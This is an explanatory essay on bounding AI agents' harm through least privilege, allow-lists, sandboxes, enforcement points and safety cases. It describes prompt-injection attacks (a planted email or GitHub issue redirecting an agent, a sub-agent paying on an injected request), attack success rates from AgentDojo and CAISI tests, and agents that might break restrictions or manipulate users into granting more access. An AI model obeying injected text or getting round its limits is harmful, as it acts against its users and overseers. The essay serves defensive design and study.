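# Limiting AI agents' permissions and actions to bound the harm they can do

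## Why lists of possible harms are incomplete for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal set by a person. A model without tools can only advise. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes such a model as suggesting a list of steps, which the user carries out one by one. An agent sends the email, changes the file or pays the bill itself, so its mistakes have direct effects. Developers can try to make the model behave well through training and instructions, and they can also restrict what it has access to, however it behaves. Restriction is an old idea from computer security. It is appealing for agents because risk is usually assessed by listing possible harms, and nobody can list everything that an agent with a couple of dozen tools might do.

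### How an agent acts

An office assistant might have six tools, which are programs that let it read its user's mail, fetch web pages, send mail, edit files, delete files and make payments. Each request to a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments (for an email, the recipient, subject and text). The assistant's action space is the set of all tool calls it can make, counting each combination of arguments separately, so the tool for sending mail contributes as many actions as there are possible emails.

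Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write this in the standard notation of agent theory. At step t the agent sees an observation o_t, which is only a part of the computer's full state. Given that observation and the user's instruction i, it picks an action a_t from the action space A:

a_t ~ π(· | o_t, i)

Here π is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and "~" means that the choice is typically a random draw, so the same request can lead to different runs. The notation separates two things that a safety measure can change. Training a model to refuse bad requests changes π, and with it the probability of each action, whereas removing a tool changes A, and the agent cannot take an action outside A.

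Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' release notes for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application that the user runs, called the host, opens a separate client for each server, a program that offers tools for some purpose such as mail or files. Under the specification in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a list of the server's tools and receives each one's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it expects. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call, and the server executes it and returns a result, which the model reads before it chooses again. The specification recommends, but does not require,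 that a person always be able to deny a call.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools may change over time or differ with the access rights attached to the request, which complicates risk assessment. Servers can also be combined freely. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), no server can see into another, and only the host holds the whole conversation and enforces security policy. The programmer who wrote a mail server may never have heard of the payments server used alongside it, and only the host can catch problems that arise between the two.

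### Risk as a list of scenarios

A conventional risk assessment starts from a scenario list, an inventory of the ways a system could cause harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the exercise to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the list answers all three, with a scenario s_i, its probability p_i and its damage x_i, and the risk is the whole set:

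R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the office assistant, one line might be "emails a draft contract to the wrong client", with a chance of one in a hundred per month and a cost of $5,000. Another might be "deletes a shared folder", which is less likely but does more damage. The expected loss is the sum of each line's probability multiplied by its damage. Kaplan and Garrick disliked that single number because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve that shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

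Whether assessors add up the risks of the listed scenarios or plot them as a curve, a scenario missing from the list counts as zero risk, just as if they had studied it and found it impossible.

Kaplan and Garrick paraphrased a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, who objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite and that the worrying ones are those nobody has thought of. They granted the point but replied that any alternative to building reactors has an incomplete list too, so incompleteness alone is not enough reason to reject reactors. They added that an assessor can include an "other" category and estimate its probability as for the rest of the list, based partly on the evidence that nothing in that category has happened yet.

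In a keynote 37 years later, Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism, though he blamed undemanding regulations more than the method itself. Aven (2016), in *Ignoring scenarios in risk assessments*, adds that assessors also drop scenarios they have identified but judge too unlikely, and that many of these together may not be negligible. For example, if a list leaves out a thousand independent scenarios, each with a one in ten thousand chance of happening per year, the chance that at least one happens in a year is just under 10%.

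The "other" line would probably work less well for an agent than for a reactor. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, so years without an unlisted failure are evidence that such failures are rare. An agent's tools can change in a week, and its developer may replace the underlying model every few months, so part of its record comes from a system that is no longer in use. Some of the danger also comes from people who deliberately look for unlisted paths. Engineers also can't use even a well-judged probability for "other" to decide what to fix. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty from causes a risk model leaves out, and it discusses bounding analyses for them, which is similar to capping an agent's damage without naming the cause.

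Scenario lists are still useful. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends them for advanced AI because historical data are scarce, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) breaks scenarios into smaller pieces that are easier to model. Developers can use a good list to decide where to look first, but not to certify that everything missing from it is safe.

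### Counting what an agent can do

Suppose an agent has 20 tools and takes 10 steps. Neither number is extravagant. The simulated workplaces in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) give an agent between 9 and 30 tools, and some tasks in a widely used test suite, AgentDojo, need up to 18 calls. If the agent can use any tool at any step, the number of possible sequences is

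20^10 ≈ 10^13

or about ten trillion. An assessor who read one sequence per second, without sleep, would need some 325,000 years. With 5 tools the number is 5^10, about 10^7, and the same assessor would finish in under four months.

These figures leave out the arguments, which make the number of possible actions far larger. A 100-character message using only lower-case letters and spaces can take about 10^143 forms. Most are gibberish, but a harmless email and a ruinous one differ only in their arguments.

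Cutting an agent's tools from 20 to 5 does not make it a million times safer, because the harm it can do depends on which tools remain. Suppose the 15 removed tools, such as a calculator, a spell checker and a unit converter, can do no damage even in combination, while the remaining 5 can read mail, send mail, edit files, delete files and make payments. The cut has removed only harmless steps, and every harm that was possible before is still possible.

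Suppose instead that the developer keeps 19 of the 20 tools and removes the only one that can send information out of the system. The number of possible ten-step sequences falls from about 10 trillion to about 6 trillion, which is still far too many for anyone to review. But the agent can no longer leak information through that tool, no matter how many steps it takes, and this rules out even leaks that nobody had thought of.

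There are too many possible sequences of actions to list, and their number is a poor measure of danger. It is more useful to study the reachable set, which is every state of the world that the agent could bring about, directly or through others, given its permissions. Finding the limits of that set takes some care. Email is the office assistant's most obvious outgoing channel, but fetching a web page also transmits the page's address, which can contain a password. A payment may include a reference line that can also carry information. Removing the mail tool would leave both channels open.

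### Permission instead of exclusion

Listing what a program may do, instead of the harms to prevent, is a much older idea than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder faced a similar problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which describes design principles for shared computers. They wrote that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving a system meets it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. One of their eight principles is fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A program has no access by default, and the system identifies the conditions under which it gets some.

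They argue for this by comparing the effects of mistakes. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to block a legitimate request, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in one that excludes access tends to allow a request that should have been refused, which normal use may never reveal.

For the office assistant, a list of forbidden acts might begin with "do not email payroll files outside the company". The assistant could still paste the salaries into the body of a message or put them into a web address. Each prohibition blocks only a route its author thought of, so the list has the same gaps as the list of scenarios it was based on. An allow-list specifies what is permitted, and everything else is blocked. It might let the assistant send mail only to addresses in the company directory and make payments only to existing suppliers. Its author does not need to have thought about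 payroll. The drawback is that the assistant cannot answer a new customer until someone adds the address, but the user will notice this the same day.

Allow-lists can be wrong too. An entry that permits any number of payments under $500 can empty an account. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. An allow-list also needs an enforcement point, a mechanism outside the model that checks each action and can block it. Instructing the model to write only to colleagues is not enough, because the model may not follow the instruction.

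A permission is a right to act directly on a resource, such as writing to one folder. An agent's authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs, agents and people. An assistant without a payment tool still has some authority over money if a clerk in accounts pays whatever it requests by email.

Four restrictions apply these ideas to agents. Least privilege gives the agent only the permissions its job needs. Capabilities are unforgeable tokens that name a resource and grant the right to use it, and they tie the agent's authority to a particular request. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes the agent's code can access. A reversibility rule lets the agent act on its own only where someone could restore the earlier state with the means and rights already available.

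### Prompt injection and the AgentDojo tests

Much of the evidence about these restrictions comes from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attack works because language models lack a formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). For example, the user might ask the office assistant to summarize the inbox, and one email might contain a line telling it to forward last month's bank statements to an outside address first. If the assistant complies, it acts with the user's own permissions, so the attacker needs no stolen password or flaw in the mail software.

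AgentDojo, a test suite by Debenedetti and colleagues, measures how often this happens. It simulates office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking, each with its own tools and with data that the agent's tool calls change. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill. The suite pairs these tasks with attackers' goals from the same setting, such as emailing a security code to a stranger, and plants the injected text where the agent will come across it. The first version had 629 attacked cases. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) used a version with 949.

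Researchers report two main numbers from the suite. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Task completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly, measured with and without an attack. Both are needed because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but complete no tasks. Ordinary code determines both by checking the agent's output and the final state of the simulated world, for instance whether money was transferred, because a second AI model acting as judge might itself be manipulated by the injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the suite also gives the agent the attackers' goals as plain requests, to test whether it can achieve them at all.

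Without added defences, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured an attack success rate of 45.63% for GPT-4o and 33.23% for the newer GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and they ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to none, so the gap between the models is somewhat uncertain.

Even these figures can make an agent look safer than it is, because they depend on which attacks the testers try. *CAISI's Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests on an agent running a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases in the office setting. After a joint exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to design attacks for that model, the best new one succeeded in 81%. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate across five attacker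 goals from 57% to 80%. That average also combines very different harms. One goal was to send an innocuous email, and another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

AgentDojo is a list of attack scenarios, and it had gaps. CAISI found that the original suite did not cover running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, or sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. When CAISI staff added these goals, the agent often complied. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that the bulk-theft tasks have since become part of the main suite. This probably accounts for much of the suite's growth from 629 cases to 949. A defence that blocks every attack in AgentDojo has stopped 949 known attacks, but whether it would stop an unlisted one depends on how it works. A filter that recognizes the wording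 of those attacks may miss a new one, while an agent with no way to send data out cannot leak it, however the attack is worded.

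## The argument for limiting what an agent can reach

Nobody can list every course of action open to an agent with 20 tools, but it may still be possible to say where all of them stop. Let R be the agent's reachable set, and let H be the set of harmful states, such as "the company's money is in a stranger's account". If no state belongs to both sets,

R ∩ H = ∅

the agent cannot cause any of the harms in H, whatever it does. The proof is short. A harmful scenario that everyone had overlooked would still be a sequence of permitted actions ending in a harmful state, and that state would then belong to both sets. Nobody has to foresee the scenario to rule it out.

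Suppose the office assistant keeps only two tools, one that reads the calendar and one that writes notes in its own folder. No sequence of calls to these tools can transfer money, whether the assistant is competent, confused or following instructions that a stranger planted in a meeting invitation. The argument depends only on the action space A, not on the policy π. Developers can make promises about A much more confidently than about π, because they chose the tools, while the policy came out of training.

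### The worst case over every agent

Most useful agents need permissions that could do some harm, so an assessor also wants to know how likely harm is if the agent makes the worst permitted choice every time. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, calculate this with a method from control theory. They describe the agent's surroundings by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. For each combination of facts s, a filter outside the model holds a list D(s) of permitted actions, which always includes stopping and handing over to a person. The worst-case probability of harm within k steps is then

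V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. V is 1 in every harmful state and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. V is also 0 in every other harmless state when no steps are left. The calculation works backwards from the end of the task.

In an invented example, an agent starts in a scratch folder and may switch folders. Each switch has a 2% chance of putting it in a protected directory, where it may delete files, which counts as harm. With two steps, the agent's highest possible chance of causing harm is 2%. With ten, it can try the switch up to nine times and still have a step left to delete files, so the maximum is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17%. If the filter forbids deletion in the protected directory, the maximum is zero. As long as the filter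 works, no agent can exceed these figures, including agents that haven't been built yet.

Baheri and Wei estimate the probabilities from logs of ordinary runs, using the most dangerous value wherever the logs allow a range. In one test, they logged 4,000 runs of a well-behaved agent in a simulated file system with two routes to harm, neither of which the agent took. A simpler filter treated everything absent from the logs as impossible and certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent under that filter caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked both routes while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action.

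Their engineers still had to supply the list of facts and the possible results of each tool call. The guarantee fails if they overlook a result. Checking logs can reveal problems with the list of facts but cannot prove that it is good.

For a real agent, the argument that harm lies out of reach has four premises:

1. The agent affects the world only through channels its developers know about.
2. Every channel passes an enforcement point.
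3. The enforcement point holds, so the agent cannot break it or go around it.
4. The developers can describe the effects of the actions that the enforcement point permits.

### People as a channel

Almost every agent writes text that people read, and nobody can remove that channel. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) compare a chatbot that leads a person to commit a crime to a program that passes dangerous code to another machine as data. They conclude that no general method can verify that such text is safe. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) warn that a future AI system might manipulate a poorly informed user into giving it more access. The reachable set would then grow after the assessor had measured it.

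A company can treat each person who reads the agent's messages as another channel through which the agent can act, and count what that person can do as part of the agent's authority. A clerk who may pay out $500 a day on request adds $500 a day to that authority, and a finance director adds much more. The company can require a second approval from someone who never reads the agent's messages, and it can prevent users from widening the agent's permissions from inside a conversation. These measures are probably enough in an office with known staff and fixed spending limits, but they do little for a public chatbot with millions of readers, because nobody can put a useful limit on what all those people could do.

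### Several routes to the same action

Saltzer and Schroeder called for checking every access to every object, a principle they named complete mediation. This is harder to achieve when an agent has several ways to do the same thing. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a shared system in which one agent clicks through screens, another calls an API and a third issues tool calls. A rule attached to the mail tool does not stop an agent from opening the webmail page in a browser and clicking "Send". *SecureGARD* (2026) notes that policies written for one interface do not readily carry over to other tools that perform the same action.

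OpenAgentFlow intercepts each action just before it leaves the agent and converts it to a common format, so that one set of rules covers both clicks and tool calls. SecureGARD translates different tool calls into shared types of action, such as "send a message", and applies its rules to the type. Both depend on correct translation. Where a developer controls the resource itself, putting the check there is simpler. All routes to the mail account end at the mail server, so a list of permitted recipients on the server covers even routes the developer never thought about.

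### What an enforcement point can check

An enforcement point may work as its designers intended and still allow harmful actions. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines the permitted actions as those that meet every declared condition and whose estimated risk stays under a ceiling. The model may choose freely among them, so it can take a permitted action whose content is harmful in a way the conditions do not cover.

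Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules. It must not pay any recipient more than a fixed total per day, it must send nothing after the user withdraws its access, and it must not email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. Ordinary code can check the first two rules exactly, for example by adding each new payment to the recipient's total for the day. Whether an email contains personal information depends on its meaning, so only a fallible judge, such as another AI model, can decide. Such a judge misses some violations and blocks some innocent messages. Ray shows that there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors for a given body of information, and that combining several judges cannot improve on it unless they bring in new information.

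Developers can often replace the question of what a message means with one that code can answer, such as who will receive it. If an assistant can email only three colleagues who already have access to the personnel files, its emails cannot directly reveal those files to an outsider, whatever it writes. It can still send those colleagues an insult or a wrong budget figure, and the developer has to judge whether such harm is tolerable.

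A check on actions also cannot make an agent do something. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) traces this limit to a 2000 result by Schneider about programs that monitor other programs. A monitor that can only stop an execution can prevent bad events but cannot make good ones happen. The paper's gate, which refuses wrong bookings and lets the agent continue, still leaves errors of omission. If an assistant's job is to renew a company's insurance, the insurance can lapse because the assistant does nothing, and taking away permissions makes that more likely. Baheri and Wei exclude such cases by assuming that stopping is always safe. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that edits files but poor for one that runs a hospital's alarms.

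### Running programs

Many agents have permission to write and run programs, and a program can do almost anything. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. They construct an agent that runs a program p and, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent will run q requires predicting whether p finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

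An allow-list does not help if it includes an interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program it receives as text. The agent can then do harm through the programs it sends to the interpreter, while calling only approved tools. Franco and Gershenson add that limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle but still intractable in general.

This is a serious objection because all coding agents need something like an interpreter, but the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that blocks every dangerous program and allows every harmless one. A checker could still block every dangerous program by also blocking some harmless ones or, in the simplest case, by blocking everything.

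Limiting what a program can reach also bounds its effects without requiring anyone to predict what it will compute. If a program runs in a sandbox with no network connection and no other way out, its results stay there whatever they are. This prevents harms that require crossing a boundary, such as leaking a file or moving money, but not harms from the output itself, such as when a user later installs subtly flawed code on a live system.

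### Permissions that go out of date

A correct description of a permission's effects can later become wrong. A supplier's email address may pass to a new owner, or someone may save the payroll in a folder that used to hold only drafts. Baheri and Wei's guarantee still holds if the model changes, but not if the environment, the permissions or the definition of harm changes. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing restrictions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. A developer can also make permissions expire, so that an approved address needs renewal after, say, 30 days. That limits how long an error lasts, but an address that changes hands on the second day would still be approved for the remaining 28 days.

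### Lists of channels instead of lists of scenarios

A sceptic could say that this only replaces a list of scenarios with a list of channels, which can also have gaps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives this objection some support. It sets out a procedure for writing restrictions in which the designer lists the types of action an agent can take and the outcomes to prohibit, then works out the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each outcome and forbids that sequence. For AgentDojo's office setting, this produced 15 restrictions, which covered 100% of the prohibited outcomes. The paper notes that this figure refers to the designer's list, not to all possible harmful sequences.

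Proponents reply that channels are finite and designed. Someone installed each tool, opened each network connection and issued each password, and the system's settings record most of these. The number of channels also grows slowly. An agent with 20 tools has 20 channels and 190 pairs of tools to inspect, compared with about ten trillion possible sequences of ten tool calls. Finding and closing an overlooked channel prevents every scenario that depended on it.

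The reply is good but incomplete, because some channels are accidental and do not appear in any settings file, such as a web address that carries a password out of the system. A single overlooked channel can also make an unlimited number of scenarios possible.

Another weakness is the need for a list of harmful states, H. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that it seems impossible to state the difference between right and wrong conduct formally without enumerating every case. Developers can avoid this problem by defining H more broadly than necessary. For example, H could include any payment to anyone who is not an existing supplier. Many such payments are harmless, but nobody has to decide which of them are wrong. The reachable-set argument removes the need to foresee the routes to a harm, but someone still has to specify which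 harms matter, or describe the whole reachable set and judge that its worst state is tolerable.

### When harm remains within reach

In most deployments the reachable and harmful sets overlap, since an assistant that can pay suppliers can pay the wrong one. A weaker claim still holds. Let F be the event that enforcement fails during a task. Harm must then occur either with such a failure or without one:

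P(harm) = P(harm and F) + P(harm and not F)

Harm together with a failure cannot be more likely than a failure alone, so

P(harm) ≤ P(F) + P(harm and not F)

The last term is the probability of harm within the permitted set. The inequality holds whether or not the two kinds of event are independent. It also covers unforeseen scenarios, because any harm that requires breaking a limit falls under F and all other harm falls under the last term. Ray applies the same kind of bound to the separate steps of a task. If a task has ten tool calls and enforcement fails on each with a probability of at most 0.0001, the probability that it fails at least once during the task is at most 0.001.

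The size of the losses matters as much as their probability. Suppose an agent works inside limits with these invented figures:

| Event | Probability per task | Loss | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fails | 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Harm within the limits | 0.01 | $500 | $5 |

Harm within the limits is ten times as common as enforcement failures and would fill most of the incident log, but it accounts for only about 0.5% of the expected loss. Eliminating it would save a developer $5 per task, while reducing enforcement failures by 1% would save $10. The two losses would be equal only if enforcement improved 200-fold, to five failures per million tasks.

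The table assumes that every failure costs the full million, which is too pessimistic if an agent sometimes gets past a limit by accident and does nothing with the extra access. But a failure rate of 0.001 is hard to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of task and attack tested.

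### Why abler agents may strain the limits

The probability that enforcement fails depends on the agent as well as the enforcement point. Suppose the enforcement point has ten independent flaws, and the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and using each one during a task. The probability of failure is then about 0.001, as in the table. If a more capable agent has a 1 in 100 chance per flaw, the probability rises to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The expected loss from failures rises from $1,000 to about $96,000 per task, although the enforcement point is unchanged. The more capable agent would probably also make fewer ordinary mistakes within its limits, so enforcement failures would account for an even larger share of the remaining risk.

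Baheri and Wei's guarantee covers every choice among the permitted actions, however capable the agent, but it assumes that the filter itself holds, and a more capable agent might break it. They ran a scripted agent and six versions of small open models behind the same filter. Without the filter, the worst of them caused harm in 84.7% of runs, and with it none did in 1,050 runs. But the models could reply only with the name of a tool, so they had no means of attacking the filter.

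Stix and colleagues expect that much more advanced systems may get around such restrictions in ways nobody can currently foresee. They also expect companies to give more capable agents wider permissions, because those permissions make the agents more valuable. If they are right, failures will become both more likely and more harmful.

### Removing the hazard

If enforcement may weaken, developers can instead reduce the harm a failure would cause. Chemical engineers call this approach inherently safer design. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI set out the idea in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz described the usual practice as identifying hazards and then adding equipment to control them. He proposed avoiding the hazards by keeping less of a dangerous material,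 using a safer one or dropping the dangerous operation.

Two disasters illustrate the point. At Flixborough, England, in 1974, a leak from a plant that oxidized cyclohexane caused a huge explosion. Plants of this type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid because only a little of it reacted on each pass and the rest had to be recirculated. Ten years later, a plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic intermediate that it stored only for convenience. If the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of about a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*.

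An agent can lose a million dollars only if it can reach a million dollars. If the company in the table gives its agent an account holding $10,000, the expected loss from enforcement failures drops from $1,000 to $10 per task, even if enforcement doesn't improve. Kletz also recommends replacing a large reaction vessel with a long, thin tube where possible, because the tube's width limits how fast it can leak. The equivalent for an agent would be an account that the company tops up by a small fixed amount each day.

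Kletz distinguishes inherent safety from two weaker kinds, active and passive protection. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to replace it. A non-flammable material is inherently safe because it removes the possibility of fire. For an agent, a monitor that raises an alarm resembles the spray, and a sandbox resembles the insulation, since it works all the time unless someone misconfigures it. Giving the agent no way to pay resembles using the non-flammable material.

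The comparison has limits. Unlike a chemical, an agent can search for ways around a restriction and replace what engineers remove. An agent that has lost its payment tool but still has an interpreter, a network connection and the bank password could write a new tool, so the password has to be removed too. Kletz described his suggestions as "aims, not panaceas", and some hazards are part of what a product does. The plant at Bhopal did not need its stock of methyl isocyanate, but an email assistant that cannot send email is of little use.

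### Safety cases and the Loss of Control Playbook

Developers can use the reachable-set argument in a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. One of their illustrative targets is a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They expect developers to argue in early safety cases for advanced AI that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model could cause one, developers would instead have to show that safeguards would prevent it or that the model would not use its abilities to cause it.

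*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims that safety cases make. One group is "capability-limited" claims, where "capability" means what a system can do, not the security token. Some of these claims rest on the model's own tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Others rest on controls outside the model that block commands to industrial equipment, block connections to outside databases, or restrict the system to running approved tools in an isolated environment. Lee and colleagues also count refusals as an outside control if a separate filter produces them.

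Lee and colleagues give an example of a deductive argument, which is that a system without external network access cannot send sensitive data out. This is the reachable-set argument for one harm, and it has the same weak points, since a person who reads the system's output could carry the data out. They warn that deduction needs stable premises, and that new tools or model updates can invalidate earlier evidence. They think listing every hazard is infeasible for AI, so they combine deductive arguments about containment with statistical estimates of the remaining risk. The inequality is split in much the same way, with one term for enforcement and one for harm within the limits.

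Lee and colleagues also describe a control argument for a system that is able to cause serious harm. The argument has three claims: restrictions keep the system from using that ability, nobody will modify the system so that it can use it, and nobody will steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The claim about theft is necessary because the restrictions are not part of the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the restrictions.

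Stix and colleagues recommend restrictions because researchers do not agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, what those abilities consist of or how strong they would have to be. They argue that policymakers can limit where a system operates, its permissions and its affordances without settling these questions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the means to create cloud accounts. An agent might have the affordance of reaching a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would reject deployment whatever the safeguards.

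They regard this as a measure for today and the near future, and expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken the restrictions in the longer run. They also ask policymakers to consider every action that an affordance could enable. This is impossible for something as broad as internet access, and it brings back some of the difficulty of predicting what an agent might do. But they also ask whether the system needs the affordance for its task at all, which a developer can answer from the task alone.

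## Least privilege: giving an agent only what its task needs

Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It is another of the eight principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Their paper begins with an airline that works roughly this way. A reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for anyone whose name the clerk can supply, but only a flight's boarding staff can print its passenger list. If the police ask the reservation desk for the list, the clerk can't print it, so the request goes to a manager.

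Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, because a program cannot damage anything it has no access to. It also reduces the interactions between privileged programs. If four programs on a company's system can make payments, there are six pairs whose interaction might cause a wrong payment, and an investigator has to check all four programs. If only one program can make payments, there are no such pairs, and the investigator has only that program to check.

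### Why it is hard to say what a task needs

The author of a traditional payroll program can read its code and list every file it opens, but a user's request does not determine which permissions an agent needs, because the agent's steps are not fixed in advance. If the user asks the office assistant "When am I meeting the auditors?", it could read the calendar or search the mail. Either permission is enough and neither includes the other, so there is no single smallest set, and someone has to decide which permission is less sensitive. *MiniScope*, a system that works out permissions for agents, makes such choices with a cost model, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the answer is unique.

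Developers can also test which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes running a coding agent with all the permissions requested in its instructions, then repeating the task with one permission removed. If the finished code still passes its tests, the agent did not need that permission. But an agent that is refused a permission may finish the task another way, so the result depends on which other permissions it still has. In the auditors example, the calendar and the mail search would each look unnecessary when tested alone, but the agent could not answer the question with both removed.

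*PRISM* (2026) runs tasks repeatedly in a resettable environment, groups them into roles with few permissions, and assigns each new task to a role based on its description. The roles had 78.3% fewer permissions than full access, and an attacker who took over the agent could reach 15.9% of what full access would have exposed. The agent completed 78.2% of tasks.

Asking a model to write the permissions is easier but unreliable. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included others it did not need.

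### Five places to cut

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists five levels at which a developer can apply least privilege: the tool inventory, the invocation, the arguments, the data and the delegation. Suppose a user tells the office assistant, "Email Dana the total of our March invoices."

The tool inventory is the set of tools the agent can see. This task needs only the tools for reading and sending mail, so the developer can hide the other four, which fetch web pages, edit files, delete files and make payments. Hiding tools is the simplest restriction, but it doesn't limit what the remaining tools can do, so the assistant can still email anyone.

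At the invocation level, least privilege means allowing a tool call only when the current step requires it. The assistant should send one email, at the end of its task, so an enforcement point can block any email while the assistant is still reading invoices, as well as any second email.

Limits on arguments can restrict the recipient to Dana's address and the mail search to invoices from March. The recipient limit is probably the most valuable, because it prevents the assistant from emailing the invoices to a stranger. The search limit is riskier than it looks, because a supplier may send its March invoice in April. A search that stops at 31 March would miss it and give Dana the wrong total without an error message.

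At the data level, least privilege limits how much a tool returns to the model. The mail tool could return only the sender, date and amount of each invoice. This protects the bank details in the message and keeps out most of the text where an attacker could plant an instruction.

Least privilege also applies when the assistant starts a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job. A sub-agent that adds up the invoices needs the amounts but no access to mail. Surapani and colleagues describe how a sub-agent can exceed what the user authorized. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices, and a planted message requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service accepts a valid credential and pays. The first agent is a poor choice to set the sub-agent's limits, because models in a second benchmark,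 cited in *From Procedures to Permissions*, tended to give sub-agents too much access to the workspace.

Current permission systems often cannot express these limits. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application partial access to an account. An OAuth permission to send email typically allows sending to any recipient. *OAuthHub* (2026) looked at 62 applications for Google Workspace and judged from their descriptions that 50 requested more data access than they needed. This was partly because the available permissions were too coarse. An application that only changes one folder may have to request write access to the whole drive.

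### Fixed at installation, per task or per step

Permissions fixed at installation have to cover every task the agent might receive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store their projects in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two tools, both read-only. The excess matters because anyone can post an issue on a public repository, and researchers have shown that an instruction planted there could lead an agent to publish its user's private code.

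An agent's permissions also tend to grow over time. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick to set up. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add write access, usually more than the new job requires, without redesigning the role.

A system can instead grant permissions when a request arrives and withdraw them when the task ends. Suppose the office assistant makes one payment a day, during a task that lasts ten minutes. A per-task permission lets it pay only during those ten minutes, rather than at any time of day as a permission fixed at installation would. If it reads an email containing injected instructions at any other time, the email cannot make it pay. During the task, it is as exposed as before unless the system also limits the payee and the amount.

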